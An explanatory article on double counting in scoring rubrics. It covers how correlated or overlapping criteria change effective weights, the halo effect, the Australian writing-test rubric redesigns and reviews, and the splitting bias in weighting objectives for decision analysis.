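# Double counting in evaluation: redundant and correlated criteria

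## How overlapping criteria count the same quality twice

In evaluation, double counting means unintentionally giving credit or blame for the same aspect of quality through more than one criterion. It can happen wherever people judge something by scoring its parts and adding up the scores, as they do with school essays, universities, hospitals, grant applications and the answers of AI language models. The designer gives each part a weight, usually expecting the weights to determine how much each part matters, but they don't when two parts overlap, because the quality those parts share is counted under both.

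A criterion is one aspect of quality that someone scores separately. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with a description of what each level of performance looks like. Teachers have long used rubrics, and AI developers now use them both to test language models and to train them. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, define a rubric as a set of pairs, each joining a written requirement to a number for its importance. The usual way to get from there to a single number, the composite score, is a weighted sum:

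composite = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ is the score on the first criterion, w₁ is the weight the designer stated for it, and so on. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the same formula for language models in *Not All Criteria Matter*, except that each x is 1 if a checking model finds that the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. They note that most existing methods give every criterion the same weight.

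### Two essays

Suppose a teacher marks two essays out of ten for accuracy, clarity and readability, all with equal weight.

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Readability | Total | Total with clarity and readability merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay X | 9 | 5 | 5 | 19 | 14 |
| Essay Y | 5 | 8 | 8 | 21 | 13 |

If a form scores clarity and readability separately, Essay Y beats Essay X by 21 to 19. But most teachers use both words to mean how easy an essay is to follow. If the form merges them into one criterion, X wins by 14 to 13, even though nobody has changed their mind about either essay. Y won on the original form because it counted ease of reading twice.

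Merging the two writing lines raises accuracy's weight from a third of the total to half. X leads by four points on accuracy and Y leads by three on writing, so X wins whenever accuracy carries more than three-sevenths of the weight, or about 43 percent. A composition teacher might well want writing to count double, and then Y is the right winner. But that teacher could give a single writing criterion a weight of two, where everyone can see it. The three-line form doubles the weight of writing only because it lists the same quality under two names.

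Yang and colleagues give an example from language models in which two answers discuss longer hours. One explains the benefits and drawbacks. The other is less informative but makes a recommendation, which three overlapping criteria each reward. When the criteria are weighted equally, the less informative answer scores higher.

### What overlap does to influence

To see the effect across a whole class, or a whole state's schools, look at how the scores vary. A criterion on which everybody gets 7 adds 7 to every total and moves nobody past anybody else. Any ordering comes from the differences between scores. So one natural measure of a criterion's actual influence is its share of the composite's variance, variance being the average squared distance from the mean:

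share of criterion i = wᵢ × Cov(xᵢ, composite) ÷ Var(composite)

Cov is covariance, which measures how much two scores vary together. When two criteria each have a variance of one, it equals their correlation. Shear and Nath (2024), in *Nominal and Effective Weights of Composite Accountability Ratings*, recommend this measure but acknowledge that influence has no single definition. Educational testers have used it for decades. They call the stated weight "nominal" and the actual influence "effective".

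An evaluation might add up scores for clarity, readability and accuracy with equal weights, where each score has a variance of one. Clarity and readability correlate at 0.9, and accuracy is uncorrelated with both. Clarity's covariance with the total is 1 (with itself) plus 0.9 (with readability) plus 0 (with accuracy), or 1.9. Readability's is also 1.9, and accuracy's is 1. These covariances sum to 4.8, the variance of the total, so clarity and readability each account for about 40 percent of that variance and accuracy for about 21 percent (the extra point is rounding). A designer who set equal weights probably expected 33 percent each.

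| Correlation between clarity and readability | Share of clarity | Share of readability | Share of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 38% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 40% | 40% | 21% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Most of the shift happens well before the two criteria become identical. At 0.9, accuracy has already lost nearly everything it stands to lose.

The shares become unequal in this way only when the criteria are unevenly correlated. If all three criteria correlated at 0.9 with one another, each would again hold a third of the variance, and the shares would look balanced even though the rubric measured nearly the same thing three times.

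A gap between stated weight and actual influence can also come from differences in how widely scores vary. Shear and Nath calculated each criterion's share of influence in Colorado's 2022–23 ratings of 420 high schools. The state gives 40 percent of the weight to growth (how much students improve), 30 to achievement and 30 to readiness for college and work. Growth has the largest stated weight but had the smallest influence, 28.7 percent. The three criteria correlate quite evenly, at 0.60 to 0.69, so overlap is unlikely to explain the gap. Spread is a more likely cause, since achievement scores had nearly three times the variance of growth scores. When Shear and Nath rescaled all three to equal variance, growth's share rose to 40.7 percent. The three-criterion example gives every criterion a variance of one so that only correlation can move the shares.

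The 40 percent figure for clarity depends on a convention for dividing shared variance. Of the total variance of 4.8, each criterion supplies 1 by itself, and clarity and readability jointly supply the remaining 1.8. The formula assigns half of that 1.8 to each. Carlson (2014), in *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish*, shows that a component's unique contribution to the variance has an unambiguous definition only when the components are uncorrelated. An equally sensible calculation measures how much of the variance in the total someone still can't predict if they know every score except clarity. Because readability largely predicts clarity, the answer is 0.19 out of 4.8, or about 4 percent. (For accuracy, the same calculation still gives 21 percent.) Clarity's influence is therefore 40 percent or 4 percent, depending on whether it gets credit for what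 it shares with readability. The two figures are compatible because clarity strongly affects the total but adds little information that readability doesn't already provide.

A criterion's share of the variance also depends on which kind of variance is measured. Brennan (2016), in *Nominal Weights in Multivariate Generalizability Theory*, constructs a test with 100 multiple-choice questions worth 60 percent of the score range and four written-answer questions worth 40 percent. The written answers account for 42 percent of the variance in what test-takers would score on average over many such tests, which is close to their intended weight, but 68 percent of the error variance, which comes from the luck of which questions came up.

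### Why scores rise and fall together

A correlation of 0.9 between two columns of scores can come about in several ways, and the right response differs.

The simplest way to count a quality twice is to word criteria so that they overlap. Aich and colleagues give the example of an essay rubric with five points for clear writing, five for clarity of prose and five for writing that is easy to understand. Few people would write such a rubric on purpose, but milder versions do get used. Humphry and Heldsinger (2014), in *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity*, examined a rubric for children's stories. At one level, its criterion for form requires a beginning and a complication, and its criterion for organisation requires two or more connected ideas. A child who writes a beginning and a complication has almost automatically connected two ideas.

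Sometimes one criterion is a prerequisite of another. A program has to compile (translate into something a machine can run) before it can pass its tests. Suppose that 80 of 100 programs compile, and 40 of those pass. If each criterion is worth one point, the two scores correlate at about 0.4, even though compiling and passing are different achievements. The 20 programs that don't compile lose both points, possibly because of a single missing bracket.

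A common cause can also make criteria correlate when their meanings are unrelated. Across 414 Colorado high schools, Shear and Nath report a correlation of 0.89 between points for average maths scores and points for average reading and writing scores on the SAT, a college admissions test. That is as strong as the correlation between clarity and readability in the example above, even though maths and reading are different skills. Many factors outside school affect average achievement, as Shear and Nath point out, and some of them plausibly raise or lower scores in both subjects.

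The correlation may also come from the person doing the scoring. The halo effect is a rater's tendency to let an overall impression colour the scores on separate criteria. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after reviewing ratings in which superiors had judged the same men on intelligence, industry, technical skill, reliability and other traits. The correlations between traits were suspiciously high and even. Thorndike concluded that raters tended to think of a man as generally good or generally inferior and "to color the judgments of the qualities by this general feeling". Some of the figures appear in *Procedures in employment psychology*, a 1926 textbook by Walter Bingham and Max Freyd. In one judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets, intelligence correlated at 0.58 with leadership, 0.64 with character and 0.51 with physique. Some link between intelligence and leadership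 is believable, but the correlation between intelligence and physique seems to come from the judge. This is an inference from plausibility, because the ratings alone can't separate a halo effect from a real association.

Later researchers have defined halo in several ways. Some attribute it to the rater's general impression, some to one salient trait that affects the ratings of others, and some to a failure to tell the criteria apart. Humphry and Heldsinger add that all these definitions place the cause in the rater, whereas in the school writing test they studied, the layout of the rubric produced much the same pattern.

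### Correlated but not redundant

Two criteria are redundant if they assess largely the same requirement, and correlated if their scores move together. Many things can produce a correlation, so a high one is a reason to examine the two criteria more closely, but it doesn't prove that they are redundant.

Aich and colleagues offer two tests for the closer look. Their main one, the additional-signal test, is whether keeping the criteria separate yields genuinely different information or just rewards the same property again. The remove-one test is to strike out a criterion and see what changes. If the rubric still evaluates the same things and only the allocation of points is different, the criterion was redundant. Both tests work on meaning, so a designer can apply them before anyone has scored anything. (Numerical tests exist as well, and most of those need scores.)

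The SAT scores pass the tests easily despite their 0.89 correlation. Dropping maths might reorder only a few schools this year, but the rating would no longer cover maths, and a school that stopped teaching it properly would not be rated lower for it. Clarity and readability fail unless the teacher can describe an essay that does well on one and badly on the other. This is sometimes possible, because a contract can be unambiguous but miserable to read. A rubric that defines clarity as a lack of ambiguity and readability as ease of reading therefore has two criteria. The tests apply to the criteria's definitions, since their labels can make them seem more or less distinct than they are.

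Prerequisites are harder to classify. Aich and colleagues say they are not redundant, and one of their examples is a program that compiles and passes its tests. They reasonably keep both criteria, because without the compiling criterion a rubric can't distinguish a program that runs but gives wrong answers from one that doesn't run at all. But they also count a criterion as redundant when another fully subsumes it, and a program that passes its tests must compile. The difference between a prerequisite and a subsumed criterion is therefore less clear than their examples suggest. Under either label, the program with the missing bracket loses two points. Whether that is double counting depends on whether the designer meant a program that won't run to lose both.

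Some developers prefer to keep overlapping criteria. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes a method in which a language model writes criteria from the standpoint of several different roles. The method deletes only exact duplicates and keeps near-duplicates. One reason is that a model asked to merge criteria may introduce its own biases. Another is that when several roles independently come up with similar criteria, their agreement may be a sign that the criterion matters, and merging would lose that information. This is a fair argument for giving such a criterion more weight, but a weaker one for setting the weight by counting paraphrases, because an idea that one role phrases in three ways gets the same boost as an idea that three roles share.

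### Indicators of one quality, or parts of a whole

Many disagreements about overlap stem from a disagreement about what the composite is for. The criteria can be treated as indicators of a single underlying quality, which the measurement literature calls reflective, or as separate parts that together make up a whole, which it calls formative.

Intelligence tests are the standard example of reflective measurement. *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility* explains that the usual model treats scores on the separate tasks as effects of an underlying attribute. In this model, each score is a multiple of that attribute plus its own error. The tasks should correlate because they share a cause. If they didn't, there would be little reason to think they measured one thing.

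The cost of a holiday is a simple example of a formative measure, because its parts (the flight, the hotel and the meals) define the total. No underlying "expensiveness" causes the three prices, and they don't need to correlate. Counting the hotel twice gives the wrong total.

(Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, would call the holiday a composite, and keep "formative" for cases where the listed parts cause something that exists apart from them and may have other causes too. Many writers use "formative" for both, and for questions of double counting the looser usage does little harm.)

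A high correlation between two criteria can be a reason for or against keeping both, depending on whether they measure one quality or are parts of a whole. Suppose clarity and readability are two imperfect measures of one quality, good writing, with independent errors of equal size. A correlation of 0.9 then means that 90 percent of the variance in either score reflects real differences in quality and 10 percent is error. Averaging the two scores cancels some of the error and raises the real share to about 95 percent, which is why testers deliberately add similar questions. If the criteria are parts of a whole, a second criterion for the same part gives that part more weight without the same gain in accuracy about the whole.

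Another difference is that removing a question from a reflective test makes the result a bit noisier but doesn't change what it measures, while removing a part from a formative total changes what the total means. Kruasom describes how people who confuse the two start with a broad list of parts, drop the ones that correlate weakly with the rest, and end up with a consistent scale for a narrower concept under the old name. In the three-criterion example, that procedure would remove accuracy.

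Scores alone cannot show which reading is right. Kruasom points out that models with different meanings can fit the same data equally well, and that highly correlated indicators aren't necessarily interchangeable, since shared wording, a shared method or a shared environment can also produce correlation. *A widely used corporate digital-transformation index is not fully measurement-invariant* examines an index that rates companies by counting words under six headings, and concludes that its data cannot show whether the six are signs of one attribute or components of an index. Researchers also choose the wrong reading in practice. *Satisfaction with quality of ICU care for patients and families* follows the usual practice of treating questionnaire answers as reflections of satisfaction, but then argues that most of them are better understood as contributing to it. Some critics reject formative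 measurement altogether because they think it confuses a thing with its causes.

A rubric can also be both at once. Kruasom describes structures in which several indicators reflect each dimension and the dimensions jointly form the whole, and the essay rubric fits that description well. Clarity and readability both measure the quality of the writing, so the teacher can average them. Accuracy and writing are separate parts of a good essay, so the teacher has to decide how much each should count. If those two parts have equal weights and the correlations stay the same, accuracy's share of the variance rises from 21 percent to 51 percent.

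## A school writing test in which nine criteria received nearly the same score

For years Western Australia tested the writing of every pupil in Years 3, 5 and 7 (about ages 7, 9 and 11). Each child wrote a story, and a trained rater scored it on nine criteria. The separate scores often failed to show differences within a child's writing, such as good ideas but bad spelling, because a child who got a 2 on one criterion tended to get a 2 on nearly all of them. Humphry and Heldsinger tried to find out why, suspecting first the raters, then the wording of the rubric and finally its layout.

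### Totals in multiples of nine

In the version of the test the study started from, about 200 raters a year scored around 87,000 stories, some of them by Year 9 pupils. Raters scored seven of the nine criteria from 0 to 7, punctuation from 0 to 6 and spelling from 0 to 5, so the highest possible total was 60.

Totals on a test this size usually form one smooth hump, but these formed three, with peaks near 9, 18 and 27. Those are the totals for a child who scores all 1s, all 2s or all 3s on the nine criteria. About 55 percent of pupils got the same score on at least seven criteria. The peaks didn't match the year groups' averages, so the humps didn't come from the separate year groups. The same children's reading and maths scores showed nothing similar.

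Because all nine criteria moved together, the test lost mainly detail. It sorted pupils into three broad groups. In one large high school, about 40 percent of pupils scored within a five-point range (25 to 29). A teacher who consulted the nine scores for help with a particular child would often have found the same score on every criterion.

One of the nine criteria asked for an "on-balance judgement" of the whole story, on the grounds that a story can be better than the sum of its parts. Spelling, ideas and the rest therefore counted twice, once under their own criteria and again in the overall judgement. Since the designers chose this, it isn't double counting in the strict sense, but it gave raters a reason to settle on an overall level before they looked at anything else.

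### Looking for the cause

Raters made that overall judgement before scoring the other criteria, so Humphry and Heldsinger suspected a halo effect. To test for it, they gave each of 27 raters a single criterion. Nine different raters scored each of 632 stories without knowing one another's scores. If the repeated scores came from one rater's impression influencing every criterion, they should have disappeared. The researchers were surprised to find that the repeated scores persisted.

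The experiment is good evidence that the similar scores were not mainly caused by one rater repeating a number, so separate raters are at best a partial remedy. It is weaker evidence against general impressions having an effect, because someone who scores only subject matter still reads the whole story, including its spelling mistakes, and nine people who read the same good story may all form the same good impression. Able writers also tend to be good at several things at once, and no arrangement of raters would remove that correlation.

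Humphry and Heldsinger turned next to the wording. The overlap between form and organisation in the earlier example also took in a third criterion, subject matter:

| Criterion | What a story needs for a 2 |
|---|---|
| Form of writing | A beginning and a complication |
| Subject matter | Some internal consistency of ideas |
| Text organisation | Two or more connected ideas |

A seven-year-old who writes that her family went to the beach and then her brother got lost could score a 2 on three criteria for the same achievement. A child who moves from the first level to the second therefore gains three points instead of the one that a single criterion would have given.

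The researchers rewrote the descriptions so that they had nothing directly in common, and 20 raters used them to score 300 stories. This rewording, probably the first repair most people would try, made the repeated scores only modestly less frequent. The trial was small, and the article gives no figure for the reduction.

The remaining explanation was the rubric's layout. Like most rubrics, it was a grid with nearly the same number of levels for each criterion. Humphry and Heldsinger point out that no theory of how children learn to write implies that spelling, vocabulary and story structure each develop in the same number of steps. People choose equal numbers because a grid is easy to draw up and use. If a criterion has more levels than raters can tell apart, they have to invent distinctions, most easily by falling back on an overall judgement or repeating a familiar pattern. If it has too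 few, they can't record differences that they do see. In both cases, the scores on separate criteria end up more alike than the skills they are meant to measure.

The researchers also tested this explanation with simulated scores. The odd distribution appeared when simulated raters tended to repeat a score across lined-up levels, but not when the rubric's levels really did line up and the raters had no such tendency. This makes repeated scoring a likelier explanation than a coincidence in the way children develop, but a simulation can't show why real raters repeat scores.

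### The redesigned rubric

The team in charge of the state's English tests then wrote a new rubric. They compared about 100 real stories and described the differences they could see, without deciding in advance how many levels any criterion should have. For vocabulary they found seven distinguishable levels, and for paragraphing only three. (Scores start at 0, so seven levels means a top score of 6.)

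| Top score | Old rubric: nine criteria, 60 points | New rubric: ten criteria, 42 points |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Overall judgement, vocabulary, sentence control, form of writing, subject matter, text organisation, purpose and audience | None |
| 6 | Punctuation | Overall judgement, vocabulary, sentence structure |
| 5 | Spelling | Spelling, ideas |
| 4 | None | Narrative structure |
| 3 | None | Punctuation within sentences, characterisation and setting |
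| 2 | None | Punctuation of sentences, paragraphing |

When about 200 raters used the new rubric on roughly 72,000 stories, the scores formed one hump instead of three. The clusters had appeared in five successive years before the change but did not appear in the three years after it.

Given that timing, the new rubric was almost certainly responsible, but it is less clear which part of it was. Both the number of levels and the criteria changed. The new rubric split punctuation into two criteria, added paragraphing, and dropped purpose and audience. Its descriptions came from real stories rather than the state curriculum's general account of typical progress. The pupils differed too, since only the earlier group included Year 9. Humphry and Heldsinger attribute the improvement mainly to the unequal levels because the two earlier trials had made the other explanations look weak. This is reasoning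 by elimination, and one of the eliminations rests on those 300 stories. A direct test would keep the criteria and their wording as similar as possible and vary only the number of levels.

Using the clusters to judge whether the redesign succeeded is also a problem. Humphry and Heldsinger cite technical work showing that clusters like these arise when the criteria have equal numbers of levels and raters also tend to repeat scores. The redesign removed the first condition, which could flatten the clusters even if the second remained. A story can't score 3 on every criterion, for example, when two of them have a maximum of 2. Suppose a rater judges a story to be about half as good as a story can be and scores every criterion accordingly. On the new rubric, that rater gives 3 out of 6 for vocabulary, 2 out of 4 for narrative structure and 1 out of 2 for paragraphing. These different scores still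 come from a single judgement.

Humphry and Heldsinger say the shape of the distribution is only a symptom. They also cite raters' comments and an examination of scoring patterns as signs that raters were making finer distinctions. But they give no figure for the new rubric to compare with the 55 percent. The redesign clearly spread out the totals, but it is less certain that it made the ten scores more independent of one another.

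When an evaluation adds up raw scores, giving criteria different numbers of levels also affects their weights, because a criterion with more levels can contribute more points. Spelling ran from 0 to 5 on both rubrics, but its share of the available points rose from 8 percent to 12 percent because most of the other criteria lost levels. Raters can distinguish more levels of vocabulary than of paragraphing, but that doesn't make vocabulary three times as important. A designer who uses unequal levels needs to set the weights separately.

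### Why a fall in reliability could be good news

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between pupils rather than error. It fell slightly with the new rubric, from about 0.96 to about 0.94. Humphry and Heldsinger still judged the new rubric more valid, meaning that it better measured what it was designed to measure.

The two judgements are compatible because of how testers estimate reliability. The index that Humphry and Heldsinger used depends on how well the criteria agree with one another, and it is calculated as if each criterion were separate evidence. If a rater makes one judgement and writes it down nine times, any mistake in it appears in all nine scores, and averaging can't cancel it. The scores still agree perfectly, so the index is close to 1, even if a second rater would have chosen a different number.

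A small drop in the index can go with a large drop in agreement between the criteria. By the usual formula for adding up equally good criteria, nine criteria with an average correlation of 0.73 have a reliability of 0.96, and ten with an average correlation of 0.61 have a reliability of 0.94. The researchers' index comes from a different statistical model, so these correlations are only a rough guide. The drop in the index doesn't prove that repeated scoring declined, because leaving out the Year 9 pupils would also lower reliability. A narrower range of ability leaves less real variation to detect.

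Better evidence for validity comes from a separate study that Heldsinger and Humphry published in 2010. Twenty judges each looked at about 100 pairs of pupils' texts and picked the better one in each pair. A statistical model can use choices like these to place every text on a single scale without a rubric. The resulting scale correlated at 0.921 with scores from the new rubric, so the two methods share about 85 percent of their variance. This is strong support for the total score but little support for the ten separate scores, because the judges chose between whole texts, and a rater who scored every criterion to match a general impression might agree with them just as well. The 2014 article also has no matching correlation for the old rubric, so the figure can't show that the new one is an improvement.

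### The national test and its critics

Humphry and Heldsinger acknowledged that they hadn't shown that their findings held more widely, though they had seen similar runs of equal scores in several other Australian testing programmes. A much larger trial followed when Australia replaced its state tests with a national one, NAPLAN (the National Assessment Program – Literacy and Numeracy), with a rubric based on the new Western Australian one. The national rubric dropped the overall judgement and added a criterion for audience, which covers how well the writer engages and affects the reader. It has ten criteria with maximum scores between 2 and 6, which add up to 47 points for a story and 48 for a persuasive text.

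The best-known criticism of the test came in 2018 from Les Perelman, a retired American academic who specialises in writing assessment. According to Education Career's *NAPLAN writing criticised*, the New South Wales teachers' union commissioned his report, which called the test "defective in its design and execution" and predicted that pupils would waste time memorising spelling lists. NSW Teachers Federation's *NAPLAN fosters bad writing* (2018) quotes him as saying that a focus on low-level skills draws attention away from more important parts of writing. These complaints are about how much emphasis the test gives each skill. A rubric can give spelling too much weight without counting it twice, and changing the weight would fix that.

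Two technical reviews in 2020 did find overlap. ACER's *WAR* (2020), a review of the rubric by the Australian Council for Educational Research, supported part of the complaint about emphasis. It counted only 15 of the 47 points for a story under audience, ideas, and character and setting combined. It also found that markers could use the same evidence under several criteria. The descriptions for low scores on audience, vocabulary and cohesion (how well the parts of a text connect) all mention that the text is short, so a child who writes very little can lose marks three times for the same reason.

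ACER also raised the possibility that NAPLAN counts some skills twice, because a separate language test also covers spelling, grammar and punctuation. In that test, pupils mostly correct sentences that someone else has written, which may be a different skill from writing correct sentences of their own. NAPLAN also reports the tests' results separately, so a skill covered by both tests gets double weight only if someone adds the results together.

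ACER then used factor analysis to look for separate skills in the scores from 2018 and 2019. This method finds how few underlying dimensions can account for the correlations among a set of scores. One dimension was enough in all 16 sets of data. When ACER divided the criteria into six about the author's choices and four about the conventions of written English, the correlation between the two groups was between 0.93 and 0.96. Audience had the strongest correlation with the common dimension, at 0.83 to 0.92. It was also the best predictor of the total, and ACER suspected that markers were using it partly to score overall quality, a judgement that the national rubric had dropped.

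The scores could fall on a single dimension even if markers told the criteria apart. ACER allows that writing may be one skill, in which case a single overall score would be the right way to mark it. It also warns that markers' habits could be hiding smaller but real distinctions between the criteria.

Criteria with different numbers of levels sometimes still received similar scores. In ACER's figures for one group of about 161,000 Year 3 pupils in 2019, the most common score was 2 on eight of the ten criteria. For vocabulary, 83 percent of the pupils got a 2. The rubric has to cover everyone from Year 3 to Year 9, so markers use only a few of its levels for any one age group, and for the youngest pupils these are much the same levels on most criteria. Eight-year-olds may also write at a similar standard, and these counts don't show which scores went to the same child.

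### One marker or two

Humphry (2020), one of the redesign's original advocates, wrote the second review, *Review of the NAPLAN marking rubrics for Narrative and Persuasive Writing*. He found "pronounced rating tendencies" in the national rubric despite its unequal levels. To find out how much of this came from the markers, he took texts that two people had marked and compared how often particular pairs of scores occurred when one marker gave both scores and when each score came from a different marker. Because both counts use the same texts, real differences between pupils can't explain the gap.

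| Pair of scores on persuasive texts | How many times as often it occurred with one marker |
|---|---|
| Audience 3, ideas 3 | 1.17 |
| Audience 5, ideas 4 | 1.4 |
| Audience 6, punctuation 4 | 1.7 |
| Audience 6, ideas 5 | 1.9 |
| Vocabulary 5, spelling 6 | 2.0 |

The last two rows are pairs of top scores. A text was about twice as likely to get full marks for both vocabulary and spelling if the same person judged both.

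The experiment with 27 raters showed that repeated scores persist when different people mark each criterion, but Humphry's comparison shows that they become less common. Using separate markers seems to remove the part of the pattern that arises within one person's judgement. It leaves any part that comes from the rubric, real differences in ability or an impression the markers share, and Humphry grants that separate markers may still form similar overall judgements. In 2014 he and Heldsinger had ruled out a general impression as the main source of the pattern. By 2020 he thought it was perhaps the most likely explanation in the national test, though he said the cause couldn't be determined from the data.

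He also looked for pairs of criteria that overlapped in meaning and found little clear overlap. This fits the earlier trial, in which rewording had helped only modestly. The finding is consistent with ACER's example of the short text, but it suggests that such examples explain only part of the pattern.

Repeated scores may also exaggerate differences between strong writers. If a marker who is impressed by a text raises several scores together, the text gains several points that a slightly less impressed marker would withhold. Between 2013 and 2019, the spread (standard deviation) of writing scores was on average 25 percent larger in Year 9 than in Year 5, while reading scores showed no similar increase. Humphry thought the extra spread was probably an artefact of the marking. Comparisons of paired texts also indicated that the rubric stretches the top of the scale, although older pupils may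 really differ more in how well they write.

He recommended using fewer criteria. For persuasive writing, he thought one criterion might cover most or all of what the rubric divides among audience, ideas, text structure and the other criteria for the author's choices. He wanted markers to weigh the features within a merged criterion against one another, because pupils would often get too low a mark if they had to show all of them to earn a score.

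ACER preferred to change the task. Ten scores for the same text will always be related to some extent. ACER's alternative, which it had used in Afghanistan, was to set three short pieces in 30 minutes: a story, a set of instructions and a note to a relative. Markers give four scores for the first and three each for the others. The ten scores then come from three texts, so one poor start can't affect all of them. The drawback is that pupils no longer have to sustain a longer piece, and ACER expected people to object to that.

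### After the reviews

The rubric remained in use after both reviews. *NAPLAN 2025 Technical Report* (2026), from ACARA, the authority that runs the test, describes a story rubric with the same ten criteria, the same unequal levels and the same 47 points. A stable marking guide allows comparisons between years, which is one practical reason to keep it. ACARA's rules for supervisors do treat the same score across many criteria as a warning sign, one of the patterns to raise with a marker.

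The reliability of the 2025 NAPLAN writing test was 0.96 by one method and 0.90 by another. The two methods agreed to within 0.01 on every other NAPLAN test. ACARA doesn't explain the gap. Repeated scores could contribute, and ACER had already warned that they inflate the reliability figures, but the gap alone doesn't show that they are the cause.

Two criteria, paragraphing and punctuation, failed a routine check in 2025. The check tests whether each criterion separates strong writers from weak ones as sharply as the statistical model predicts, and the model estimates a writer's strength from all ten scores. If most of those scores rise and fall together, a criterion that measures something separate will look faulty. ACER had found that paragraphing had the weakest correlations with the common dimension among older pupils, at 0.40 to 0.54. Dropping it would make the test look more consistent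 and measure less. But Humphry found that markers couldn't clearly separate several levels for punctuation, or the top two for paragraphing in persuasive texts, so the failures may reflect real weaknesses in the two criteria.

Other research hasn't settled whether unequal levels work as a remedy. Ellison (2026), in *A systematic review of rubric types and their influence on marking and feedback efficacy*, examined 63 studies of university rubrics and found their descriptions of the rubrics too inconsistent to show which design features matter.

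Humphry suspected that workload was part of the problem, since markers who are short of time may rely on an overall judgement and give a familiar pattern of scores. VCAA's *Writing marker information*, Victoria's guide for people who want to mark the 2027 test, estimates that a practised marker marks eight to ten texts an hour. At that rate, each of the ten scores takes about 40 seconds, including the time spent reading the text.

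## What happens to weights when a criterion is split in two

The designers of the Australian writing tests decided how many points each criterion was worth. In many other evaluations, managers, experts or local residents say how much each criterion should count. This is common in decision analysis, which helps people choose between options by scoring them against several objectives. Researchers in that field have found that people tend to give an objective more total weight when the form splits it into parts, an effect called the splitting bias. For example, the weights people give to air, water and wildlife usually add up to more than the weight they give to "environment" when it is listed on a single line.

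### The experiments

Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight three objectives. The researchers described the same objectives with three, four, five or six attributes (the lowest-level criteria), so that people saw some objectives in more detail than others. People gave significantly more weight to the more detailed objectives.

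The bias appeared with several weighting techniques. It was somewhat smaller when weights were inferred from people's judgements of whole options than when people weighted each attribute separately. Weber and colleagues thought that an objective's parts come to mind more easily when the form lists them.

Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, reports average weights from a later Finnish experiment with two headings, one split into two parts and the other into four. When people weighted the headings whole, the averages were nearly even, at 0.53 and 0.47. When they weighted the six parts separately, the heading with four parts received an average total of 0.64, a gain of at least 11 percentage points. The other heading lost weight even though it was also split. The 0.64 is close to the 0.67 that the four-part heading would have received if all six parts had been weighted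 equally.

All five studies of splitting reviewed in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) found that it changed the weights. Splitting has a similar effect when people choose between gambles. When Guhling and Römeis (2026) displayed one of the events that decide the payoffs as two separate events, the option that paid more in that event became about 19.5 percentage points more popular. Each further split added less than the one before.

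Most of the early evidence consists of group averages, which *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) criticises as a guide to individuals. One person in the Finnish experiment gave the larger heading about the same weight whether it was left whole (0.77) or split into parts (0.79). A shift in the average means that some people changed their weights, but it can't show how many did, and shifts in opposite directions can cancel out. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen, 2001) looked at individuals and found that splitting a criterion sometimes lowered its weight.

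### Why the weights shift

One explanation is that people start from equal weights and don't move far enough away from them. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, built a model on this idea to estimate the bias and remove it, and their results supported the explanation. A simple version for a form that lists all the parts together is:

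stated weight of a heading = a × (k ÷ n) + (1 − a) × w

Here w is the weight the person wants the heading to have, k is the number of lines under it, n is the number of lines on the whole form, and a is the pull towards equal weights, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Suppose someone wants the environment to count for 20 percent and a is 0.5. The environment gets 27 percent if it is one line out of three, and 35 percent if it is two lines out of four. With an estimate of a, an analyst can solve the formula for w and recover the 20 percent.

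This simple version can't explain why some people's weights fell, because in it splitting a heading always raises its weight. Pöyhönen explains the falls with her finding that people's numbers mostly reflect the order in which they rank the criteria, and only loosely how much more one matters than another. People who have to start at 10 for the least important criterion tend to go up in multiples of ten, whatever the criteria are.

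Suppose a resident filling in a form gives cost 10 points and the environment 20, so the environment has 67 percent of the weight. The form is then changed to split the environment into air and water. If the resident ranks both above cost, air and water might get 30 and 20 points and cost 10, which raises the environment's share to 83 percent. If the resident now ranks cost first, because air and water each matter less than the environment as a whole did, cost gets 30 points, air 20 and water 10, and the environment's share falls to 50 percent.

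Some weighting methods use only a ranking of the criteria, and these can produce the bias even when the person's judgments are consistent. One such method, SMARTER, gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25 to two ranked criteria, and 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11 to three. A person might always put 60 percent of the importance on the environment, divided equally between air and water, and 40 percent on cost. SMARTER gives the environment 75 percent when it is a single criterion but 39 percent when it is split into air and water, because cost then ranks first.

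### Warning people about it

Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tested whether instruction and training reduce the bias. University students and local residents weighted criteria for a real case, the regulation of a lake and river system. Most of the students avoided the bias, but nearly all the residents showed it, and the total weight they gave to a group of criteria grew in proportion to the number of criteria in it.

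The students' success may not mean much for real decisions. According to Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, some of them treated the task as a calculation exercise, aiming to keep the totals the same. A person can do that without thinking any harder about the lake. The residents are also more like the people a public authority would consult.

Changing the questions may work better than warning people. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, studied a different bias, in which weights depend on which criterion the questions use as a reference point. In their study of 336 participants, using both the most and the least important criterion as reference points reduced this bias. The study did not test splitting, so it only indirectly supports redesigning the questions to deal with it.

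### How the form can decide the result

A couple are choosing between two flats. They score each from 0 to 100 under three headings that they consider equally important.

| | Cost | Closeness to work | Character | Average of three lines | Average if character fills two lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 80 | 70 | 30 | 60 | 52.5 |
| Flat B | 50 | 40 | 80 | 56.7 | 62.5 |

Flat A wins on the three-line form. If the form splits character into neighbourhood and building, gives all four lines equal weight, and each flat gets the same score on both new lines, Flat B wins.

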